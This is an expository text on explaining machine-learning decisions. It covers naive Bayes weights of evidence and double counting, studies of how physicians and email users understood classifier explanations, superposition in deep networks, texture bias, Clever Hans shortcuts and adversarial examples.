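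All the participants had read how the computers produced the reports and passed a quiz on it. They fell roughly into two types, those who corrected for the overlap and those who averaged the reports as if there were none. On a scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (complete double counting), the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones, according to Enke and Zimmermann's appendix. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the problem but did not improve their answers.

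The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one report, although in that version the report was the correct answer. When the experimenters kept the two computers but added more reports, the error returned, even though the arithmetic was no harder. When participants switched between overlapping and independent reports and had to pay attention to which they were getting, most answered correctly. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the arithmetic, but often fail to notice or think through the overlap.

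People therefore give too little weight to independent chips and too much to a repeated report. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but general caution cannot explain both results. These results cast doubt on the idea that a physician will notice when a naive Bayes classifier counts the same underlying fact twice. She may well make the same mistake unless somebody points out the overlap.

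### Causes behind the features

So far this section has treated a category as a list of weighted features. People usually also have beliefs about why those features occur together. A father who covers his daughter's measles spots with make-up still thinks she has measles, because he believes the disease is the infection that causes the spots. A program that adds up visible symptoms would give measles a lower score once the spots were covered.

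Causal beliefs also let one fact change how strongly another counts as evidence. Suppose a physician sees a child with a fever and a rash, and suspects measles. Then she learns that the child has just had an allergic reaction to a new soap. The soap does not affect whether the child caught an infection, but it could also explain the rash, so the rash is now weaker evidence of measles. A naive Bayes classifier could add a weight for the soap, but it could not reduce the weight of the rash only in children who have used the soap.

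*The Evidence and Mechanisms Employed In Intuitive Hypothesis Testing* (Blyth, 1981), a psychology dissertation, cites similar considerations in explaining why mathematical models had failed to capture human judgement. Blyth argued that probability theory could not adequately represent causal relationships. He also thought the models neglected reasoning by analogy and the large store of knowledge a person brings to any case. His criticism of probability theory applies more to the models of his day than to probability itself, since a model with the right links between its variables can reproduce the soap example.

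A physician would have used causal knowledge to question the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk. She knows that asthma is bad for the lungs, so she would ask what else had happened to those patients. But it is hard to say when people use such knowledge. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage note that psychologists once hoped causality, among other factors, would explain why people use base rates in some problems and ignore them in others. By 1995 this had not produced a specific model of how people reason.

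### Reporting one's own reasons

People have causal theories about themselves too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when someone explains why she chose a job or turned down an applicant, she is often naming influences that would plausibly lead a person to that decision, rather than reporting what she observed in her own mind. If the real influence was obvious and plausible, her explanation will be correct, but only because her theory happened to fit.

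In one of the experiments they review, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so tended to move towards the position they had defended. Bem and McConnell then asked the students to recall the opinions they had given a week earlier. Students in a control group remembered accurately, but those who had changed their minds reported that they had held their new opinion all along. They could state their opinion, but had apparently not noticed it changing.

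In another experiment, people took a series of electric shocks and then agreed to a second series. Some had heard a good reason for continuing, and others had heard a poor one. Those who heard the poor reason learned better during the second series and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the pain was mild. But they did not describe the shocks as significantly less painful.

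Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never properly defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one later experiment from the same research programme found that participants did have some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) discusses the best-known case, in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but did not mention its position as a reason. The article argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the fabrics and chose one without knowing that position influenced her.

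This is a fair objection to the claim that people know nothing about how they decide, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on the decision. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what made the difference. If the applicant's accent influenced the loan officer without the officer realising it, the officer may accurately remember reading the file and still be unable to explain that influence.

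The timing of a report also matters. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarised debate over introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended using what people say while they are working on a problem, rather than what they say when questioned later. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage similarly had students write down their working. They could identify the method behind 84% of the answers and check it against the number the student gave.

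That works for arithmetic but is much less useful for judgements people make at a glance, and much expert work begins with such judgements. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, say that perception, attitudes and the learning of movements depend on mental processes closed to consciousness. A radiologist can give a good reason for suspecting a tumour by pointing to a shadow on the X-ray, but she cannot say how she picked it out from the other shadows.

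## Naive Bayes: adding up evidence

Anyone with a naive Bayes classifier's table can list and add up everything that contributed to one of its decisions, whereas a radiologist may be unable to explain how she picked out one shadow from the others. The total can still be wrong, and people who like the list may misunderstand it.

### Deriving the sum

Suppose a program has to decide whether an email is spam. It starts with the prior odds of spam and, for each feature, multiplies them by the ratio of the feature's probability in spam to its probability in other mail. For the result to be exact, each ratio after the first must be calculated only from emails that have all the earlier features. If "Hong" has already been counted, for example, the ratio for "Kong" must come from emails that contain "Hong". Kononenko's *Semi-Naive Bayesian Classifier* attributes this sequential form of Bayes' rule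 to a 1950 book by I. J. Good.

The sequential form is rarely usable, because few training emails, if any, will contain the same nine or ten words. Naive Bayes assumes conditional independence instead, so each ratio can come from all the training emails. In bits, the product becomes a sum:

log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here w₁ is the weight of evidence of the first feature, w₂ that of the second, and so on.

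Suppose again that one email in five is spam, so the prior is −2 bits. The words "invoice" and "payment" are each four times as common in spam as in other mail, which gives them +2 bits each. The word "meeting" is half as common in spam, which gives it −1 bit. For an email with all three words, the total is

−2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = +1 bit

so the odds are 2 to 1 and the program labels the email as spam. To see how much "meeting" mattered, a person can take it out, and the total goes up to +2. The word takes 1 bit off any other email too. Kononenko (1993), in *Successive Naive Bayesian Classifier*, shows that a naive Bayes classifier with two classes is a linear function once each feature value has its own yes-or-no input, which is also why it fails on XOR.

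With more than two classes, the program calculates a total for each and picks the highest. This makes explanations more awkward, because a weight of evidence always compares two classes. Thirty possible diagnoses make 435 pairs, and a symptom can favour one diagnosis over a second but count against it relative to a third.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose that "invoice" and "payment" always occur together. Each word appears in 8% of spam and 2% of other mail. If the words were independent within each class, 0.64% of spam and 0.04% of other mail would contain both. The pair would be 16 times as common in spam, which is worth 4 bits. But because the words always come together, the pair appears in 8% of spam and 2% of other mail, just as each word does. It is only four times as common in spam, which is worth 2 bits. The correct total is

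−2 + 2 − 1 = −1 bit

or odds of 1 to 2. The email is probably not spam, and the classifier has made the wrong decision.

Nobody could find this mistake by checking the list of weights, because each of the four numbers is correct by itself and the addition is correct too. To find it, someone would have to know how often the two words occur together, which the list does not show.

Double counting often leaves the decision unchanged. If half of all email were spam, the prior would be 0 bits, and the classifier's total for the same email would be +3 bits instead of the correct +1. The email is classified as spam either way, although the classifier calculates a probability of 89% and the correct figure is 67%. The decision changes only if the prior and the other evidence together outweigh the pair counted once but not the pair counted twice. In the original example, the prior and "meeting" came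 to −3 bits, which outweighs 2 bits but not 4.

Pedro Domingos and Michael Pazzani used this point in 1997 to explain why naive Bayes can classify well even when its independence assumption is badly wrong. A mistaken probability does no harm to the classification as long as the right class still comes out on top. But the probability itself can be absurd. If ten words that always occur together each have a weight of 2 bits, the classifier adds 20 bits when it should add 2. Starting from even odds, it would give odds of about a million to one when the correct odds are 4 to 1. (If the repeated evidence is on the losing side, the classifier comes out less confident than it should be.)

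Kononenko's semi-naive classifier is meant to correct for overlaps. It searches for pairs of feature values that depend on each other, such as a particular treatment and a particular drug, and gives each pair a single score. Fewer training cases have both values than have either one, so the pair's score is less reliable. The classifier therefore joins two values only if enough cases have both, and it requires fewer cases when the correction is larger. It requires 50 cases if joining the values would change the class probabilities by 0.1 on average, but only six if the change would be 0.3.

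Kononenko tried this on four sets of hospital records. For locating primary tumours and predicting the return of breast cancer, the program joined hardly any values and was as accurate as ordinary naive Bayes, at 51% and 79%. For thyroid disease it joined about 32 pairs of values, but accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%. For rheumatology it joined about 18 pairs, and accuracy rose from 67% to 68%. About 80% of the breast cancer patients belonged to the same class, so always predicting that class would have been slightly more accurate than either classifier.

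Still, overlap seems to have done little harm in these hospital problems. Provan and Singh (1996) note in *Data Mining and Model Simplicity* that many researchers consider naive Bayes optimal even for acute abdominal pain, which is notoriously hard to diagnose. In the survey *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, Kononenko suggests that this is because physicians try to define features that are independent of one another, which makes diagnosis easier for them too. But people don't choose the words of an email to be independent, so the hospital results may not carry over to text.

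Exaggerated probabilities cause trouble when people act only on confident answers. Kononenko's survey describes a heart disease study that counted a diagnosis as reliable if its probability was above 90%. In 98 of the patients, an X-ray examination of the arteries had ruled out the disease. When a semi-naive classifier used the other test results in stages, it reliably cleared 46% of these patients and got 3% wrong. When it used them all at once, it cleared 81% but got 11% wrong. Overlap between the tests may partly explain the increase in errors. A decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question, also cleared many more patients when it had all the results, but its errors fell from 8% to 6%.

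### A patient with a broken hip

Kononenko's survey also gives an example explanation for a real patient, a woman in her seventies who had broken the neck of her thigh bone, just below the hip joint. A semi-naive classifier correctly predicted that she would recover without complications. The table lists its evidence, from the strongest in favour to the strongest against.

| Patient's record | Bits for "no complications" |
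|---|---|
| Joint replacement and anticoagulant drugs (joined) | +0.63 |
| State of health before injury: "other" | +0.52 |
| More than 10 days from injury to operation | +0.42 |
| Examined within 6 hours, and 4 to 5 weeks in hospital (joined) | +0.21 |
| Age 70 to 80 | +0.07 |
| Transfusion | +0.07 |
| Rehabilitation in hospital | +0.05 |
| Fully mobile before injury | +0.04 |
| No additional injuries | 0.00 |
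| No general complications | 0.00 |
| Injured in a simple fall | −0.08 |
| Fracture of Pauwels type III | −0.14 |
| Female | −0.19 |
| Fracture of Garden type III | −0.30 |
| Preventive antibiotics | −0.32 |
| **Total** | **+0.98** |

The evidence in favour adds up to 2.01 bits and the evidence against to 1.03. A physician can see at once which facts counted most, and she can question whether they should. For example, if she believes in operating early, she will want to know why a delay of more than ten days counts in the patient's favour. The delay may have helped, or surgeons may have tended to postpone the operation in patients who were going to do well anyway. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

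Some rows are less helpful. The second-highest score belongs to a state of health called "other", which means little to anyone who does not know the alternatives. The highest score, 0.63 bits, belongs to a joined pair, so the physician cannot tell how much of it comes from the new joint and how much from the drugs. The Garden and Pauwels types are two ways of classifying the same fracture. Both count against the patient and may partly repeat each other, but the program did not join them.

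The bits in this table also differ from the weights of evidence in the spam example. Kononenko compares the probability of a class among patients with a feature to its probability among all patients:

score = log₂(probability of the class given the feature ÷ probability of the class)

Suppose that 80% of patients recover without complications, and that 95% of patients with a certain feature do. Kononenko's score for recovery is the logarithm of 95/80, or +0.25 bits. But the feature raises the odds of recovery from 4:1 to 19:1, so the weight of evidence is +2.25 bits. The same feature lowers the probability of complications from 20% to 5%, which gives that outcome a score of −2 bits. The weight of evidence is the difference between the two scores, 0.25 − (−2).

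Strong evidence can therefore score low in a table like this if the predicted outcome is common. When 80% of patients recover, no feature can score more than 0.32 bits for recovery, because a higher score would put the probability above 100%. The hip table does not include the prior, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.98 bits is a lot.

Kononenko's formula also leaves out normalisation. It adds the scores to the logarithm of the prior and treats the result as the logarithm of the final probability. A total of +0.98 bits nearly doubles the prior, so a prior of 60% would give a final "probability" of 118%. To normalise the results into real probabilities, the program has to work out the corresponding figure for every outcome and divide each by their sum. Leaving this out does not affect the decision, because normalisation divides every outcome's figure by the same number. But a physician who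 wants to know how likely complications are cannot get the answer from this table, even if she knows the prior.

### What physicians thought of the sums

Kononenko's survey of learning methods for medical use rates the explanations from naive Bayes as "very good" and those from decision trees as "good". It gives a "poor" rating to those from neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight. The survey also rates transparency, by which Kononenko means how well a physician can understand the model as a whole. On this measure, it rates two of the three kinds of tree as "very good" and naive Bayes as only "good".

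These ratings are easy to reconcile. A physician can use a small tree without a computer, so it makes a better reference than a table of conditional probabilities. But for a particular patient, the tree reaches a diagnosis after only a few questions, and physicians often felt it had ignored too much, while the naive Bayes sum includes everything in the record. In Michie's terms, trees are more human-executable, but physicians preferred the explanations that would take more work to calculate by hand.

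Kononenko reports that physicians thought naive Bayes solved the problem much as they did, by adding up the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Nisbett and Wilson taught psychologists to doubt such statements about one's own reasoning. A physician might well list the points for and against a diagnosis without weighing them as the classifier does. In the poker-chip experiments, people gave independent evidence too little weight.

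The ratings are hard to judge because the survey does not report how many physicians gave them, what they saw or what they were asked. In his paper on the semi-naive classifier, Kononenko thanks three specialists at the University Medical Center in Ljubljana for help that included assessing the explanations. In a 1993 comparison on four medical problems, he again judged naive Bayes better than decision trees at explaining its decisions, though he found the knowledge in the two about equally valuable. The earlier paper used the same kinds of problem, so the reports may draw on the opinions of the same few people.

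The "poor" rating for networks is even weaker evidence about people, because the survey describes no physician looking at an explanation from a network. Kononenko argues instead that a network has too many weights, all of which affect the result. He adds that researchers can sometimes extract rules from a network, but that in one case those rules averaged more than 30 conditions each, compared with two for rules learned directly from the data.

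In *Induction of decision trees and Bayesian classification*, Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues compared naive Bayes with decision trees for diagnosing sports injuries. They used 118 records of athletes and handball players from a clinic in Ljubljana. Each record had up to 49 features and one of 30 diagnoses, 11 of which occurred only once. Over ten random splits of the records into training and test cases, naive Bayes was right 69.4% of the time and the best decision tree 62.9%. On 20 new patients, the figures were 70% and 47%.

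One expert physician judged the explanations. He thought the sums were close to how physicians diagnose, and he liked that they used all the features. He thought the trees ignored significant information, and he called one of them illogical. But he had helped build the system by supplying diagnostic rules, and he knew that naive Bayes was more accurate. He may have liked its explanations partly because its answers were better. He did not judge neural networks, because Zelič and colleagues had already excluded them as black boxes.

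Joining features lowered this classifier's accuracy from 69.4% to 59.4%. Zelič and colleagues took this as a sign that the features were fairly independent. The drop could also mean that 118 records are too few to estimate how pairs of features behave.

The classifier could also assign a high probability to a wrong diagnosis. It gave one of the new patients an 82% probability of a finger joint injury and only 8% for the correct diagnosis, a sprained elbow. The tree gave the sprained elbow 13% and no other listed diagnosis more than that, so its probabilities at least reflected suitable uncertainty. A physician examining the patient would presumably notice that the elbow was swollen rather than the finger, but she would have more difficulty catching a high-probability mistake between two injuries of the same joint.

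### From fifteen rows to thousands of words

The hip table fits on half a page because physicians had recorded only 17 facts about the patient. A text classifier can have thousands of features, and designers usually show people only the strongest. This short list can mislead even if every number in it is right. Suppose the prior is 0 bits and the ten strongest words in a long email add up to +5 bits for spam. Another 200 words contribute −0.04 bits each, or −8 bits in all. The total is −3 bits, so the program classifies the email as not spam, but a list of the ten strongest words would give people good reason to think it is spam.

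Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) point out in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* that an explanation is incomplete if it presents a model with 10,000 features as though it used ten, but a complete one would overwhelm people. They therefore built a classifier that starts with only the ten words that reveal the most about an email's topic. On their messages, which were about ice hockey and baseball, using fifty words instead of ten did not make the classifier more accurate. This will not work for every task, but where it does, people can see all the evidence the classifier uses.

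### Testing what email users understood

Physicians in Ljubljana said they found the sums natural, but nobody tested whether they could predict what the classifier would do. Two experiments with ordinary email users included such tests.

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) gave 13 students with no background in computer science printed emails from an employee of the energy company Enron. Programs had sorted the emails into four folders, such as "Resumé" and "Bankrupt", and each email came with an explanation of why it was in its folder. The students could write on the printouts, move them around and suggest any improvements, and they thought aloud as they worked.

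Each student saw three kinds of explanation, for 15 minutes each and in random order. One kind came from a program that learns if-then rules, and gave the rule that had put the email in its folder, such as a rule about the sender. The other two kinds came from naive Bayes. Keyword explanations listed up to five words that counted for the folder and up to five that counted against it. Similarity explanations showed the training email that had contributed most to the decision, and marked words it shared with the new email.

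Nine of the 13 students ranked the rules as the easiest to understand, three chose the keywords, and one chose similarity. The students then predicted which folder each method would choose for a new email. Nearly all were right for the rules and for the keywords, but only four were right for similarity. They also had to explain why each method would file an email as it did. Nearly everyone gave keywords for the keyword method, some of which were correct, but only three students came close to a correct explanation for similarity.

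The students felt they understood the rules much better than the keywords, but did about equally well with both on the filing test. Stumpf and colleagues ran a small study and tested each method with a single email, so they could have missed a real difference. The contrast between keywords and similarity is more striking, because the same classifier produced both explanations. Its additive structure did not help people who were shown only a similar email.

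The one serious fault of the keyword lists was that students could not make sense of the words that counted against the folder, and nobody had anything good to say about those words. One student wondered whether they were missing from the message. The physicians, by contrast, had liked seeing evidence on both sides. They may have found it easier because they are used to thinking of symptoms that make a disease less likely, whereas few people think about which words make an email less suitable for a folder.

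Students also cared about what the words meant. One complained that "day", "soon" and "listed" were arbitrary reasons. More than half of the students' 331 suggestions and criticisms were about which words the program should use, and only 12% were about how much weight to give a word. Another 5% were about combinations of words, which a naive Bayes classifier cannot use unless somebody adds each combination as a separate feature.

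Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a program called EluciDebug, which sorts messages about hockey and baseball using naive Bayes. They recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. The program had learned from only ten messages, five on each sport, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as they could. Thirty-seven could only tell the program which sport a message was about. The other 40 also saw explanations and could add, remove or adjust the words it used.

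The explanations showed both parts of the sum. Words that favoured one sport more strongly appeared larger, and a bar chart showed the prior as the number of messages in each folder. Participants could drag a bar to give a word more weight, and the program added imaginary occurrences of that word to its counts. A layperson could correct the classifier directly because the number she was changing belonged to a word she knew.

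Afterwards, participants took a test on a new pair of topics, swimming and tennis. They read three short messages and learned that the program had trained only on these. They then said how it would classify 12 more messages, and why. A researcher who did not know the participants' groups marked only their reasons, so lucky guesses earned no points. The group with explanations scored 52% higher. On the questions about words, it averaged 14.1 points out of 16. These participants usually spotted words from the training messages that had no obvious link to the topic, while the others often named only the obvious words.

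This is better evidence of understanding than a physician's statement that a sum feels natural, but part of the advantage may come from the test, because the group with explanations was also given a chart of the important words to use during it. That group had also spent half an hour changing words as well as reading about them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice.

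The test also covered only which evidence the program used, not whether the program counted it correctly. EluciDebug counts every occurrence of a word separately. "Canadian" is about twice as likely to appear in a hockey message, so it is worth about 1 bit, and five mentions are worth 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1. But a writer who has mentioned a Canadian player once is quite likely to do so again, so the later mentions should count for less. Participants could do well on the test without noticing this overcounting, and the experiments on correlation neglect suggest that many people would miss it unless something drew their attention to it.

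Kulesza and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the finished classifiers using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and includes few that belong elsewhere. The classifiers averaged 0.85 in the group with explanations and 0.77 in the group without. People with explanations had labelled an average of 47 messages, compared with 182 in the other group, but each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much.

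But when the researchers recalculated the scores using every word in the labelled messages, the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87, because it had labelled nearly four times as many messages. The most accurate classifiers in the experiment therefore used far more words than anyone had seen on the screen, and were trained by the people who knew less about how the program worked.

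## What a deep network represents

Unlike the numbers people adjusted in EluciDebug, those in a deep network belong to units, and few units match any word. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image network in which each unit responds to one thing, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Researchers have found some units like this in real networks, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In large language models, units with one clear meaning seem to be rare.

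### Features as directions

In a deep network, a feature is any property of the input that the activations encode, such as the presence of a snout. Elhage and colleagues say they have no fully satisfactory definition. They do not want to restrict the term to concepts people already have, because a program that predicts how proteins fold might encode an important chemical structure that nobody understands yet.

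A layer with two units has two activations, which someone could plot as a point on a sheet of paper. With 1,000 units, the point lies in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues think networks mostly represent a feature as a direction in this space, so the point moves further in that direction the more strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language program. If you take the list for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", you get roughly the list for "queen". The difference between male and female is therefore a direction, and every number in the list may contribute a little to it.

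There is some reason to expect features to line up with units, because a layer's nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. But a network could use far more features than it has units, and it can store the extra ones if several features share the same units. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

### Three features in two units

Suppose that a layer has two units and the network needs three features: a snout, a wheel and a piano keyboard. Three directions on a sheet of paper are as far apart as possible when they are at 120 degrees to one another, for example

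snout (1, 0), wheel (−0.5, 0.87), keyboard (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products. If the picture contains only a snout, the activations are 1 and 0. The reading for the snout is 1, and the readings for the wheel and the keyboard are both −0.5. The next layer applies a ReLU, the nonlinearity that replaces negative totals with zero. This removes the two false readings, so in this example two units store three features without error.

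The method fails when features occur together. A snout and a wheel together give activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the method then gives each feature a value of 0.5 instead of 1.

| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Snout reads | Wheel reads | Keyboard reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snout and wheel | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
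| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reading of 0.5 for the snout could mean a clear snout next to a wheel, or a faint snout by itself. If all three features are present, they cancel out and the activations are the same as for an empty picture.

The table also shows why studying one unit at a time fails. Unit 1 is positive for snouts and negative for both wheels and keyboards, and no English word describes that combination. The three directions can be named, but a person would have to look at both units together to find them.

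Superposition is worthwhile only if the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to encode five made-up features in two units and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had units.

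Whether features shared units also depended on how they occurred in the data. Features that always appeared together tended to get directions at right angles, which don't interfere with each other, while features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions. If the same is true of large networks, a polysemantic unit will often combine things because they are unrelated, which would explain why such units look so strange to people.

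Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. Later theory describes the limits of superposition more precisely. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that if a network must recover every combination of active features using only weighted sums, the number of units it needs grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) adds that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. A person who found every direction in a network would therefore still miss part of what it represents.

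### A cat with elephant skin

Experimenters can also learn what a network responds to without looking inside it, by changing a picture and checking whether the network's answer changes. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). A convolutional neural network (CNN) searches every part of a picture for the same small patterns and combines them layer by layer. ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs that developers have long used for training.

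Geirhos and colleagues used a program to repaint pictures of objects with the texture of something else, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 categories. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and clicked on the category they had seen, and four CNNs classified the same pictures. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The CNNs chose it 17% to 43% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

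Texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the label, the network's top-five accuracy fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The same design can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on its training pictures.

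Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the test was unfair to both the networks and the human participants. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so the networks had much more texture than shape to work with. The participants clicked on icons that showed outlines of the objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about the background, since networks chose the shape more often after the experimenters removed the background texture and left the shapes unchanged.

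Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. When they smoothed away the texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into 36 squares and shuffled them, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. With nine larger squares, the network kept 83%. It seems to have relied mainly on small pieces of shape, such as part of an ear, which the smaller squares break up. The network does recognize pictures differently from people, but this may not be because it relies on texture.

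The scoring has faults too. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often disagreed when naming the textures in the original pictures. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. It also notes that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

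Newer systems choose the shape more often. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Most chose the shape between 53% and 74% of the time, and rewording the question could move the score between 49% and 72%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still favoured texture, but those also trained with language shifted towards shape.

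A change in training produced the closest match to people. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) first trained their network on blurred, low-contrast pictures in weak colours, then gradually sharpened them, as a baby's eyesight improves. One version chose the shape 90% of the time. In a different test, where the parts of a scene together form a large shape, another version recognised 36% of the shapes. GPT-4o recognised 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%, even though they were told to look for one. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

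Classifying images by shape more often does not make a network see as people do. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training made a ResNet choose shapes more often but made its mistakes less like people's. A person who expects such a network to misclassify the pictures she finds hard could be wrong more often after that training than before it.

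### Right answers for the wrong reason

A network can also classify pictures correctly by using something that has nothing to do with the object. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' movements. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in a classifier that recognised horses. Heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the answer, showed that the important part of many horse pictures was a line of text in the bottom left corner giving the photograph's source.

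About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this text, and nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out, the evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The classifier in this story was an older type of program, although people sometimes tell the story about deep networks. A deep network tested on the same collection relied on the horse and rider, and removing the text hardly affected it. But it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, recognising them by the blue borders of their pictures. The developers had filled in the borders to make every picture square, and for aeroplanes this filling was mostly plain blue. Researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

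Both systems had excellent accuracy on the test pictures, which came from the same collection and had the same peculiarities. Because each shortcut belongs to a particular set of pictures, there is no general Clever Hans score for comparing the systems of 2019 with newer ones, and developers have to look for shortcuts again whenever they change the training data. People can at least understand a shortcut like this once someone points it out, because they can see the text and the blue border themselves.

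### Changes nobody can see

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a network get it wrong. In the most disturbing cases, the alteration is too small for a person to notice, and the network confidently labels a photograph of a daisy as a jaguar.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose that a unit adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1 and a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights brightens the pixels with positive weights by 0.02 and darkens the others by the same amount. Each change is hard to see, but they all push the total in the same direction, and it rises by

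10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

which could easily be enough to change the answer. Many faint words can tip a naive Bayes sum in the same way.

This arithmetic does not explain why training would give a network such weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues in four steps that the network is using real information that people do not see. Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as malfunctions.

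1. Training rewards a network only for accuracy. It will therefore use any pattern that helps to predict the label, and a pattern that people can recognise, such as ears or a tail, has no advantage over an equally useful one that they cannot.
2. Ordinary collections of photographs contain patterns that do help to predict the label, in new photographs as well as old ones, but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse.
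3. Networks with ordinary training therefore rely partly on these patterns.
4. An attacker can reverse them and leave the visible patterns alone, which changes the network's answer but not a person's.

Ilyas and colleagues define such patterns precisely. Let the label *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature *f* be any number calculated from the picture and scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if *y* × *f* is positive on average, so that high values tend to go with dogs. It is robust if *y* × *f* is still positive on average after an attacker has altered each picture with whichever small, permitted change does the most damage. A useful feature that isn't robust in this sense is called non-robust.

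The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests the second and third steps. They imperceptibly altered each photograph in a training set so that a trained network would assign it a randomly chosen label, then gave it that label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered so that the network classified it as a cat, then labeled "cat". To a person, the photographs look mislabeled. Yet a new network trained on them did well on ordinary photographs with the right labels. The network could not have learned anything useful from the visible dogs and cats, because their labels were random. So the imperceptible changes that led to the classification "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

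In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed most of the non-robust features from a training set. A network given ordinary training on the new pictures was much harder to fool. However, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the results, the networks also became less accurate on natural images.

If the argument is right, it limits how well anyone can explain a network's answer to people. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails will make sense to them, but it won't be faithful because it leaves out some of the patterns that produced the answer. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers can't get explanations that are both meaningful and faithful unless they change how they train the network.

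They do not claim to explain every adversarial example, and they cite another researcher who constructed some that do not depend on useful features. Their experiments are good evidence that the patterns are real, but the patterns may be less foreign to people than the argument suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, so a small pattern that looks like noise by itself may be connected with something a person would recognise.

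### Can people guess what the machine saw?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess how a CNN had labelled images. They began with 48 meaningless patterns that the CNN had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob it labelled "bagel". Two hundred people saw each pattern with two labels, the network's and a random one from the same set, and guessed which was the network's. They were right 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

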